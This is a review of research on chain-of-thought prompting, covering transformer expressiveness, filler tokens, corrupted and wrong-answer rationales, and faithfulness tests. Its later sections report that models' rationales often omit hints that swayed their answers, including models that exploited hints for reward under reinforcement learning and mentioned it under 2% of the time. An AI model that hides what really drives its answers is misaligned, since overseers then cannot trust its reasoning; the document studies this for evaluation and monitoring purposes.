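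A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can provably evaluate arithmetic expressions of any given length if it writes out each step. This result is for arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps the set of possible values finite. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers answers immediately, its size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. This second result depends on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that the problem class NC¹ is different from TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow but wide circuits can solve.

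Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the expressive power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on the number of steps relative to the length of the input.

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking five cups through a long series of swaps |
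| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume a slight change to the standard transformer design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

This argument concerns the rationale that the model writes. Demonstrations come before the question, and a transformer processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the computation on the demonstrations' tokens can't use the question. Feng and colleagues explicitly leave aside which prompts trigger step-by-step writing. The argument implies only that a wrong demonstration can help if it gets the model to write useful steps of its own. GPT-4's results on the cipher are consistent with this.

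The argument doesn't imply that the model's own steps can be wrong without harm. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), summarizing such results, explains that the proofs use written tokens to store the state of a computation. A false token would therefore store a false state. The argument also doesn't explain why false sums in demonstrations hurt text-davinci-002 so much on GSM8K, since the model had as much room to write as before.

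### Dots in place of reasoning

Extra tokens might help even if they carry no meaning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by training a small Llama model, with 34 million parameters, from random weights on 10 million examples. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit sequences and has to decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 15, 75 and 20 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (5 + 5 + 0).

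On lists of 12 sequences, the model reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. When it answered immediately, its accuracy was 66%, which is close to guessing. On a related task with pairs, it scored 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without them, and 95.1% with written reasoning.

The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs, which can be computed independently of one another. Half the training examples contained such solutions. When the researchers trained the model on dots alone, using lists of 14, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than with immediate answers. The model also did not learn to use dots when the written solutions contained steps that depended on earlier results.

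In theory, dots have that limit because they let a transformer do more work in parallel but can't carry an intermediate result back into the first layer, as a written number can. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots still can't solve anything outside TC⁰, though the dots may help it solve more problems inside that class. Most word problems in the prompting studies have steps that build on one another, so dots are a poor substitute for written steps, which may be why a row of dots didn't help LaMDA on GSM8K.

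Some newer models benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 five examples that contained filler, then placed filler between the test question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers in sequence and letters in sequence worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences did worse. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on a letter task and nothing on addition.

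Filler placed before the question did not help on these tasks, as expected from the order in which transformers process text. So demonstrations probably don't help just by making the prompt longer. Having more room to compute may still be one reason maze models learned well from traces of other mazes.

### A model in which wrong steps cost more than wrong answers

Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, studied errors in demonstrations directly, in a setting simple enough to solve with algebra. Each demonstration has an input *x* (a list of *d* random numbers), an intermediate value *z* that is a weighted sum of those numbers, and an answer *y* equal to *z* plus random noise with variance σ². All the demonstrations in a prompt share the same weights, which the model has to infer. The model is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention,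 a simplified version of the standard mechanism. It first predicts the new question's intermediate value, *ẑ*, and then its answer from *D* demonstrations:

*ŷ* = (1/*D*) Σ *y*ᵢ (*a* *x*ᵢ·*x* + *b* *z*ᵢ*ẑ*), where *a* + *b* = 1

The prediction is a weighted average of the demonstrated answers, with more weight on demonstrations whose input and intermediate value resemble those of the new question. Because the model still uses the input *x*, it can partly compensate for a bad intermediate value *ẑ*. Cui and colleagues proved that this version makes smaller errors than one that predicts the answer from the intermediate values alone.

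They then added random noise to the demonstrations after training. Their analysis found that noise in the answers has a negligible effect when there are many demonstrations, while noise in the inputs or intermediate values is more harmful. Errors in the answers tend to average out, whereas an error in an intermediate value enters twice, once through *ẑ* and once through the weighting. Their simulations were consistent with this analysis.

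They state that noise in the intermediate values is costlier for any *d* and σ, but their own formula for the best weights doesn't support this:

*b* = ((*d* − 1)σ² − 2) / ((*d* − 1)σ² + 2)

When *d* = 3 and σ² = 1, *b* is zero, so the model doesn't use the intermediate values to predict the answer, and noise in them can't affect the prediction. When *d* = 11 and σ² is still 1, *b* is two-thirds, and the intermediate values affect the prediction a great deal.

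The theory fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that misleading steps sharply reduced accuracy on base-9 addition even though every demonstrated answer was right. It doesn't fit the MultiArith experiment, in which shuffling the answers reduced accuracy far more than shuffling the rationales. The theory treats a wrong answer as the right answer plus random noise, which poorly describes an answer taken from another problem. It also treats the task as averaging numbers, which poorly describes choosing which operation to perform.

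### Demonstrations with marked mistakes

The analysis led Cui and colleagues to try warning the model about errors in the steps. Each demonstration pairs a correct solution with one labelled as wrong, as in contrastive CoT, but also explains the mistake. They tested four models on five tasks, including GSM8K. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary correct demonstrations in 17 of the 20 comparisons, the same in two and lower in one. The largest gain was 8 points, for Gemini Pro on a test of ambiguous pronouns.

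The explanations of the wrong solutions seem to account for most of the benefit. With them, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained an average of 2.9 points across the five tasks, but it gained only 1.0 point when the prompt labelled the wrong solution without explaining it. On two of the tasks, it did slightly worse with the unexplained mistakes than with correct solutions alone. These results support the value of correctness, because an explanation adds correct reasoning to the prompt.

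Even the explanations can contain mistakes. In Cui and colleagues' printed example, Jane visits a bookstore on the 16th of each month, starting in October 2009, and today is her fifth visit. The explanation corrects the month from March to February but puts the visit in 2009 instead of 2010.

The gains are also smaller than the effect of choosing different demonstration questions. On a test about a table of penguins, DeepSeek 67B improved from 74.0% to 80.1% when the demonstrations included marked mistakes. With a different set of questions, it scored 81.5% without marked mistakes.

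## How a model uses reasoning placed in front of it

The rationale in a demonstration is for a different question, so it doesn't normally contain the answer the model has to give. A rationale for the model's own question can contain it. Researchers use this second kind to test whether a model depends on its written steps. They alter the rationale, put it back in the prompt, and have the model answer. If the answer stays the same however badly they damage the steps, the model probably didn't depend on them.

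### Cutting rationales short and inserting mistakes

Many later tests build on the method of Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, which wrote 100 rationales for each question, mostly three to six sentences long. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those TV owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2% as the share of Huhulians with at least four TVs.

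The researchers altered the rationales in four ways:

- They cut each rationale off after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there. In the Huhulian example, 24% became 20%, so the model arrived at 6%. This wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67%. (The researchers cite this as a case of the model picking the closest option, but the correct 7.2% was slightly closer.)
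- They replaced the rationale with rows of dots.
- They had a model reword the beginning without seeing the question, and the first model then finished the rationale.

The table shows roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without and with a rationale |
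|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model could answer nearly every question without a rationale, so damaging one had little effect. More surprisingly, the rationales on LogiQA changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its written steps without benefiting from them.

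Filler dots didn't raise this model's accuracy, so extra room to compute doesn't explain why rationales help it, although some newer models do benefit from filler. Rewording the rationales hardly lowered accuracy, so a hidden code in the wording doesn't explain the benefit either.

On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that larger models can more often answer confidently without a rationale. Their results on addition problems support this, since models of the same size changed their answers less often on easier sums.

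Researchers still use these tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied all four to compare languages. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replaced the whole rationale with a single "..." because filler that doesn't repeat gives more reliable measurements. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes a variant by Gao, who changed a number in one step by up to 3. Some GPT models still solved the arithmetic problem, so they can't have calculated the answer from the altered text alone.

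Lanham and colleagues noticed that the last sentences of a rationale almost always state the answer, so they didn't reword whole rationales. This also complicates tests that cut rationales short, because removing those sentences removes both a reasoning step and an answer the model could read off. On AQUA-RAT, the model seldom gave its final answer before the last two sentences were in place. The researchers took this as a sign that the model relied on the reasoning, but it may have relied partly on the stated answer.

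### Removing the line that states the answer

Garcia (2026) separated the two in *The Last Word Often Wins*. He took ready-made GSM8K solutions of at least four steps that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". He divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, for example by swapping plus for minus or adding one to numbers. The model read the question with the solution and gave an answer. Garcia then repeated the test with a neutral sentence in place of the answer line. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, which answered only 6% of the problems correctly from the question alone.

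| Solution in the prompt | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 96% |
| First third corrupted | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97% | 90% |
| Last third corrupted | 21% | 92% |

From the scores with the answer line, one would conclude that only the last steps matter. Without the line, the loss from corrupting those steps shrinks from 76 points to 4, and the middle steps become the most sensitive. Most of the 76 points evidently came from damage to the stated answer. (The scores with the line seem to come from 100 problems and those without it from 300, though Garcia also describes the 76-point loss as a result on 300 matched problems. The difference is too large for this to matter much.)

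The same thing happened on MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces lost 63 points when the last third contained the boxed answer, and 3 points when it didn't.

Qwen 2.5-7B's results are harder to interpret because removing the answer line lowered its accuracy from 60.6% to 27.3% even when the steps were intact, leaving less accuracy to lose. Garcia therefore looked at 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the line. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 points without it. The contrast is as clear as before, but he chose these problems after seeing the model's answers.

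In another set of 60 problems, the first steps define the quantities and the last steps don't state the answer. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 80% with intact solutions, 70% when the last third was wrong, and 3% when the first third was wrong. The part of a solution that most affects the model's score can therefore be the beginning or the end, depending on how the solution is laid out.

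### Correct steps with a wrong answer

Garcia also kept every step correct and changed only the stated answer, as in the version of the baker problem that works out 15 and then gives 18. Auto-CoT's shuffled answers created the same mismatch in demonstrations about other questions, whereas Garcia's mismatch is in the reasoning for the question the model has to answer. The model's answer can therefore match the steps or the stated answer, but not both.

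| Model | Gave the correct answer | Gave the wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

The models with 7 billion parameters almost never gave the correct answer, but two of these results come from a version with a stronger wrong ending. With the ordinary ending, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer 59% of the time and the correct one 41%. It also often put a stray minus sign in front of its answers, which Garcia ignored when scoring. If answers with the stray sign don't count as copies, Qwen's copying rate with the stronger ending falls from 100% to 30%, but its accuracy is still zero.

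Larger models copied the wrong answer less, but size can't be the only reason, since the three 14-billion-parameter models copied it at rates from 6% to 48%. The 32-billion result comes from one model and 100 problems. Garcia also concludes that where the answer is placed stops affecting corruption tests at 32 billion parameters, but he reports the test for that model only without the answer line, so there is no score with the answer line for comparison.

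An inability to follow the steps doesn't explain the copying. In a further test, Qwen 2.5-3B got 58% of problems right when given the steps without an answer line. When Garcia added a strong wrong ending, the model gave the wrong answer 87% of the time.

He then combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
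|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

Garcia puts the effect of the steps at only 1 to 5 points in the two models he tested this way, when the answer line is correct and the model can copy it. When the line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in this model and by 31 in Qwen3-8B. The answer line has an even larger effect, 60 to 93 points in this model.

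The wrong answer's position matters as well as its content. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer only 2% of the time. Instruction tuning isn't the main cause of the copying, because the base model copied the ordinary wrong line even more often, in 90% of cases.

Garcia, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in the largest commercial models is unknown. He also presents one experiment as a repeat of Lanham and colleagues' GSM8K test, but they used eight multiple-choice tests, not GSM8K. In their test of reasoning with mistakes, the model also rewrote everything after the mistake, including the answer. His results are a reason to check Lanham and colleagues' results for the same problem, but don't overturn them.

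### Shuffled words

A rationale can also help after its stated answer is removed and its words are shuffled. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a rationale. They then gave the rationale, intact or shuffled, to the same model or another one, which only had to answer. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The table shows results for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on hard problems from MATH.

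| Rationale given to the model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Shuffled in blocks of three words | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 72.3% |

The shuffled words kept 57% of the intact rationale's benefit on MMLU-Pro ((69.6 − 49.9)/(84.2 − 49.9)) and 41% on MATH-Hard. Shuffling whole sentences made almost no difference, so the model evidently wasn't following the argument from start to finish. Wang and Wei think it picks up the right answer from the words themselves and from short groups of words that belong together. They split the text only at spaces, so an equation written without spaces would also stay intact.

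Scrambled demonstrations had hurt text-davinci-002 much more, but that model had to write its own rationale and often copied the scrambling. In this experiment, the model writes only the answer, so it doesn't need an orderly example.

Copying a stated answer explains little of the benefit here. Removing every sentence that declares an answer barely changed accuracy, with a loss of about half a point on LogiQA. Cutting more and more from the end lowered accuracy gradually, without the sudden drop one would expect if the conclusion contained most of the information. The subject matter alone doesn't explain the benefit either, because Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost none.

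This experiment and Garcia's test different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Wang and Wei removed a correct conclusion, and the rest of the rationale still pointed to the same answer. Garcia inserted a false conclusion, which the model had to reject. A model could easily do without a stated answer and still be misled by a wrong one. Most of the questions were also different in kind. In a multiple-choice question, a remark in the middle of a rationale may rule out an option, while a word problem usually has no answer until the last calculation.

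Wang and Wei ran a test closer to Garcia's, replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one throughout the rationale. Accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. Their models are newer than most of Garcia's, and the altered rationales didn't necessarily end with a false answer. Either difference could explain the low rate.

### An old conclusion against new evidence

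This conflict arises in practice when a system reuses earlier reasoning after its information has changed. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, studied it with MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two similar datasets in which each question comes with passages to answer it from. In one example, they edited a passage to change the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The model wrote a reasoning trace from the edited passage, then had to answer the question with the original passage in front of it. They also ran the test in the other direction.

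The model answered in one of two setups. In continuation, the researchers put the trace in the model's own thinking, after the passages, and the model went straight on to the answer. In a separate call, they sent the trace and then the passages in a new message, with thinking switched off. The table shows how often each model followed the current passages in a conflict, and how many points of accuracy the trace added when there was no conflict. All figures are for HotpotQA.

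| Model | Followed the passages: continuation | Followed the passages: separate call | Added by the trace: continuation | Added by the trace: separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |

Across all the models that answered by continuation, 65.6% to 87.0% of answers in a conflict repeated the outdated conclusion. But deleting the trace reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both set-ups. A researcher who only deleted traces would conclude that the models used them to a similar degree in both, and would miss the large difference in how they handled a conflict.

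Much of that difference came from the order of the text. When the separate call put the trace after the passages, Gemma4-E4B followed the passages only 37.8% of the time and Qwen3-14B 28.8%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell only to 70.8%, so order doesn't explain all of the difference.

The conclusion was also the most useful part of a trace. Given only the final line, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored within 2.0 points of their accuracy with the full trace, while removing just that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. The researchers then replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. This made 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model. In 27.5% to 41.8% of the edited cases, the model answered with the inserted title, although the evidence for the correct answer was still there.

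The answers to these questions are mostly short names or phrases that fit on one line, so the final line may matter less on longer tasks. For the conflict tests, Li, Shi and Li also kept only cases in which each trace clearly stated its own answer. A trace that did not state an answer would give the model less to copy.

### Controls for corruption tests

Garcia proposes three controls for anyone who corrupts rationales to find out which steps matter. The first is to test the model with the question alone. If the model does about as well without a rationale as with one, as on ARC Easy, then corrupting the rationale can't reveal much about how the model uses it. The control also matters when a model resists a wrong answer, because the model might already know the right one. Qwen 2.5-32B could answer 30% of the problems from the question alone. On the other 70, it still copied the wrong answer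 only once.

The second control is to record where the rationale states the answer and repeat the test without that statement. The replacement text also needs checking because, as with the answer phrases in zero-shot CoT, the words just before the answer can change the score without changing the reasoning. One of Garcia's placeholders was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." After it, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

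The third is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. If a researcher corrupts only the end and accuracy falls, they can't tell whether errors elsewhere would have had the same effect. Testing all three positions isn't enough by itself. Garcia's first test covered all three and still suggested the wrong explanation until he removed the answer line.

The experiments with changed passages also suggest reporting, as a precaution, how the model received the rationale. Whether the rationale appeared in the model's own thinking or in a message, and whether it came before or after the evidence, affected the results more than deleting it did.

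Without such controls, a study may appear to show that the last reasoning steps matter most when the model was only using the answer printed there. A large drop in performance after corrupting the end of a rationale is therefore weak evidence about reasoning if the end also contains the answer, though earlier results based on such tests may still be correct.

### Text the model is still writing

In nearly all these experiments, the model reads a finished rationale. When it writes its own, it has no conclusion to copy at first and has to produce each step from the question and the steps so far. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and had it answer immediately. On 200 GSM8K problems, it was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% after the full rationale. Of the problems each model eventually solved,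 Qwen 2.5-3B could answer only 3.5% correctly after one step, and Qwen 2.5-7B could answer 4.1%.

The answers were therefore rarely settled early, and the written steps seem to have contributed to them. The increase at the end is harder to interpret, because a full rationale usually states the answer, which the model can copy.

The same small model still copied a wrong answer from its own work about as often as from solutions written by others. Garcia took 147 rationales that had led the model to a correct answer, replaced the answer line in each with a wrong one, and gave them back to the model. It repeated the wrong answer 69% of the time.

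Writing new steps did make a difference in the experiments with changed passages. When Qwen3-14B continued from an outdated trace on HotpotQA, it followed the current passages in 14.1% of the cases where the two conflicted. Adding an instruction to check the trace against the passages didn't help, with a rate of 12.9%. When the researchers had the model reason again and showed it the old trace as notes that might be wrong, the rate rose to 86.6%. The model had the same passages and the same outdated conclusion in all three cases, but it worked out the answer again only in the last.

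## What a model-written rationale can be trusted to show

People often read a model's rationale as an account of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using CoT treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. A doctor who reads rationales this way may accept a diagnosis because the steps look sound.

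In the experiments with wrong demonstrations, models could answer well even when the prompt contained bad reasoning. That reasoning came from people or earlier runs of a model, so the experiments do not show whether the doctor can trust the reasoning that the model writes for the case at hand.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Research on wrong reasoning bears on four separate claims:

- A demonstration can help although its steps are invalid.
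- A trace can be useful as training data although its steps are invalid.
- A model's answer may not depend on the rationale in front of it.
- A rationale that a model writes may be invalid or unfaithful.

A model prompted with helpful but invalid demonstrations can still write sound rationales. Given Wang and colleagues' invalid demonstrations, text-davinci-002 wrote sound steps in nearly all the cases where its answer was right. The quality of the demonstrations also doesn't show whether a rationale is faithful.

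A rationale can be unfaithful even when the answer depends on it. Suppose the prompt for the baker problem adds that a professor thinks the answer is 18. The model might write steps that lead to 18 and then answer 18 because of those steps, without mentioning the professor.

A good score doesn't establish that the demonstrations in a prompt are correct. Auto-CoT's GSM8K prompts scored well even though some of their demonstrations were wrong. Direct evidence is needed to determine whether right answers show that the model's own rationales are sound.

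### Right answers with invalid traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tests this with iGSM, a set of computer-generated school problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut) and 21 salivary glands. Each salt marsh has 21 manatees, 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. The task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, using arithmetic modulo 23, where numbers start again from 0 after 22. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23. The salt marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which is 14 modulo 23.

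The program checks that each step uses the quantities the problem prescribes, that an earlier step has defined them, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A step fails if it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, even though both are 21.

The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) from random weights on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unneeded steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems of each length.

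| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% (20) | 7.5% (256) | 31.6% (750) |
| – malformed trace | 1 | 56 | 366 |
| – wrong quantity, but the value came out the same | 14 | 130 | 234 |
| – wrong value, later multiplied by zero | 4 | 61 | 119 |
| – other | 1 | 9 | 31 |

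At the longest length in training, almost every correct answer had a valid trace. At 23 operations, nearly a third of correct answers had an invalid trace, and doubling the amount of training hardly changed that share. About half of these invalid traces were malformed, so a program could reject them without looking at the problem. The others had correct arithmetic and looked like proper solutions.

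The 31.6% figure probably overstates the danger for ordinary word problems. Quantities in iGSM can take only 23 values, so a wrong quantity often has the right value by coincidence, and zeros often wipe out earlier mistakes. With larger numbers, a wrong step would usually spoil the answer. Wei and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind only one or two of 50 correct GSM8K answers. As the iGSM problems grew longer than those in training, correct answers became weaker evidence of valid steps. This trend is more likely to carry over to ordinary problems than the rate is, because it arose without any misleading training data.

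Inferring a right answer from a valid trace was safer than the reverse. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to the right answer, while only 68% of right answers had a valid trace. A valid trace can still end in a wrong answer because the program doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies.

People have found a similar gap in ordinary GSM8K solutions by marking the individual steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared training based on final answers with training based on each step. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the two methods led to about the same number of wrong answers, but training on final answers produced more solutions with correct answers but wrong steps.

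A trace with no unneeded steps may also reflect the model's training data rather than planning. Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only what the question requires, which the benchmark's creators took as a sign of planning, but the training traces also left out unneeded steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the traces it generated at 15 operations were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

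They also gave the original model familiar kinds of problem but asked for a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unneeded steps belonged to the solution of the old question. The researchers conclude that the model no longer avoids unneeded steps in this test. That is too strong, since over 90% of the traces still had none. But the result shows that the model sometimes followed a habitual sequence of steps instead of selecting steps for the question.

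### Hints that a rationale leaves out

The iGSM experiments don't measure faithfulness. Researchers can test it by adding a hint to the prompt, then checking whether the hint changes the answer and whether the rationale mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In some of their prompts, the position of the right answers in the demonstrations followed a pattern. In others, a supposed expert suggested an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features changed the models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but that the rationales didn't mention them. Demonstrations can therefore influence an answer through something as incidental as the position of the right option, without the rationale showing it.

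In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationale mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Rationales that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed rationale can still be incomplete. When reinforcement learning had led models to exploit hints for reward, their rationales mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

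Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Depending on the model, the rationale acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, and this rate had little to do with model size.

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. The increase doesn't mean the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, his criteria for an acknowledgement were broader, and the provider may have updated the model.

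Young (2026) scored the same rationales in several ways in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* and found that the scoring method alone can change such rates substantially. One method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and had three language models vote on the remaining cases. Another had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the rationale gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The table omits the sixth kind of hint, a reordering of the options, which adds no text to search for.

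| Hint | Phrase search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
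| All cases | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion, where the two methods disagreed on 885 rationales. In 883 of those, only the phrase search and vote counted the rationale as faithful. A rationale can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent analysis. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A published faithfulness rate therefore means little without the scoring rule, and rates from different studies aren't comparable.

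What a rationale shows also depends on whether the reader sees a reasoning model's thinking section or only its answer to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the thinking section and the answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the answer suggested by a hint. The words appeared only in the thinking section in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

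These figures are rough because the search words included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can occur in a rationale that never refers to the hint. Such accidental matches are more likely in a long thinking section. Still, the visible answer lacked even these common words in two-thirds of cases, so anyone who sees only the final explanation misses much of the available evidence.

### Newer measurements without planted answers

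*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured whether a model's answer depended on steps other than the ones that should support it. This kind of unfaithfulness had no consistent connection with whether the answer was correct, but it was more common when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Checking that an answer is correct therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness, though the model's uncertainty may help to identify rationales that need closer inspection.

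*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text in conversations where users pressed them to accept false claims. The models' rationales nearly always matched their answers on whether to accept the claim. The rates of acceptance in rationales and in answers differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 after several. This is good evidence that rationales and answers match in such conversations, but a matching rationale may still have had no part in producing the answer.

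*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a different property, fidelity to a source document. It is relevant here because similar failures came with quite different rationales. Claude Sonnet's rationales most often argued that the source was misinformation before the model departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, it typically departed from the source without comment. A reader of Claude's rationale would at least learn that the model had rejected the source, although the argument might make the departure look justified.

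### Objections to hint tests

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being misleading about the rest. A network's computation is spread over many numbers, so any short account in words has to leave things out. In their tests, the hint method classed at least 80% of rationales as unfaithful. But when they removed the rationale or made the model unlearn individual steps, the answers often changed. For some models, these tests classed more than half of the supposedly unfaithful rationales as faithful.

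Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many rationales for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it reached about 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that the rationales are incomplete. That may be right, but any single rationale could still be unlikely to mention the hint. If each sample independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. More samples made little difference when hints were in metadata or marked by black squares.

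Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when information passes from the prompt to the rationale and from there to the answer, rather than bypassing the rationale. By that definition, reasoning could count as faithful even if an unmentioned hint steered the steps towards 18, because the hint's influence passes through the steps. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of the effect of unmentioned hints did pass through the steps. Such a rationale would still mislead a reader who wants to know why the steps went towards 18.

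METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect the hint in the rationale. Its researchers therefore made the clues harder. In one, an email says that the answer is 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. The solution is 11, so the clue points to 15. They combined such clues with mathematics problems that the models couldn't otherwise solve, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue.

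They examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue. In only three did the rationale plausibly omit both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This is strong evidence that rationales contain the important steps when a model can't do the task without writing them. It fits the earlier finding that Garcia's models could rarely answer word problems before writing most of the solution.

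However, METR's standard was lenient. It counted a rationale as faithful if it showed the calculation, even if the rationale gave a false source for the numbers. In one of METR's invented examples, the rationale attributes them to a dream. When the researchers required the rationale to mention the clue, the models weren't reliable even on the complex clues. The researchers had also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, which could have made the models mention them more often.

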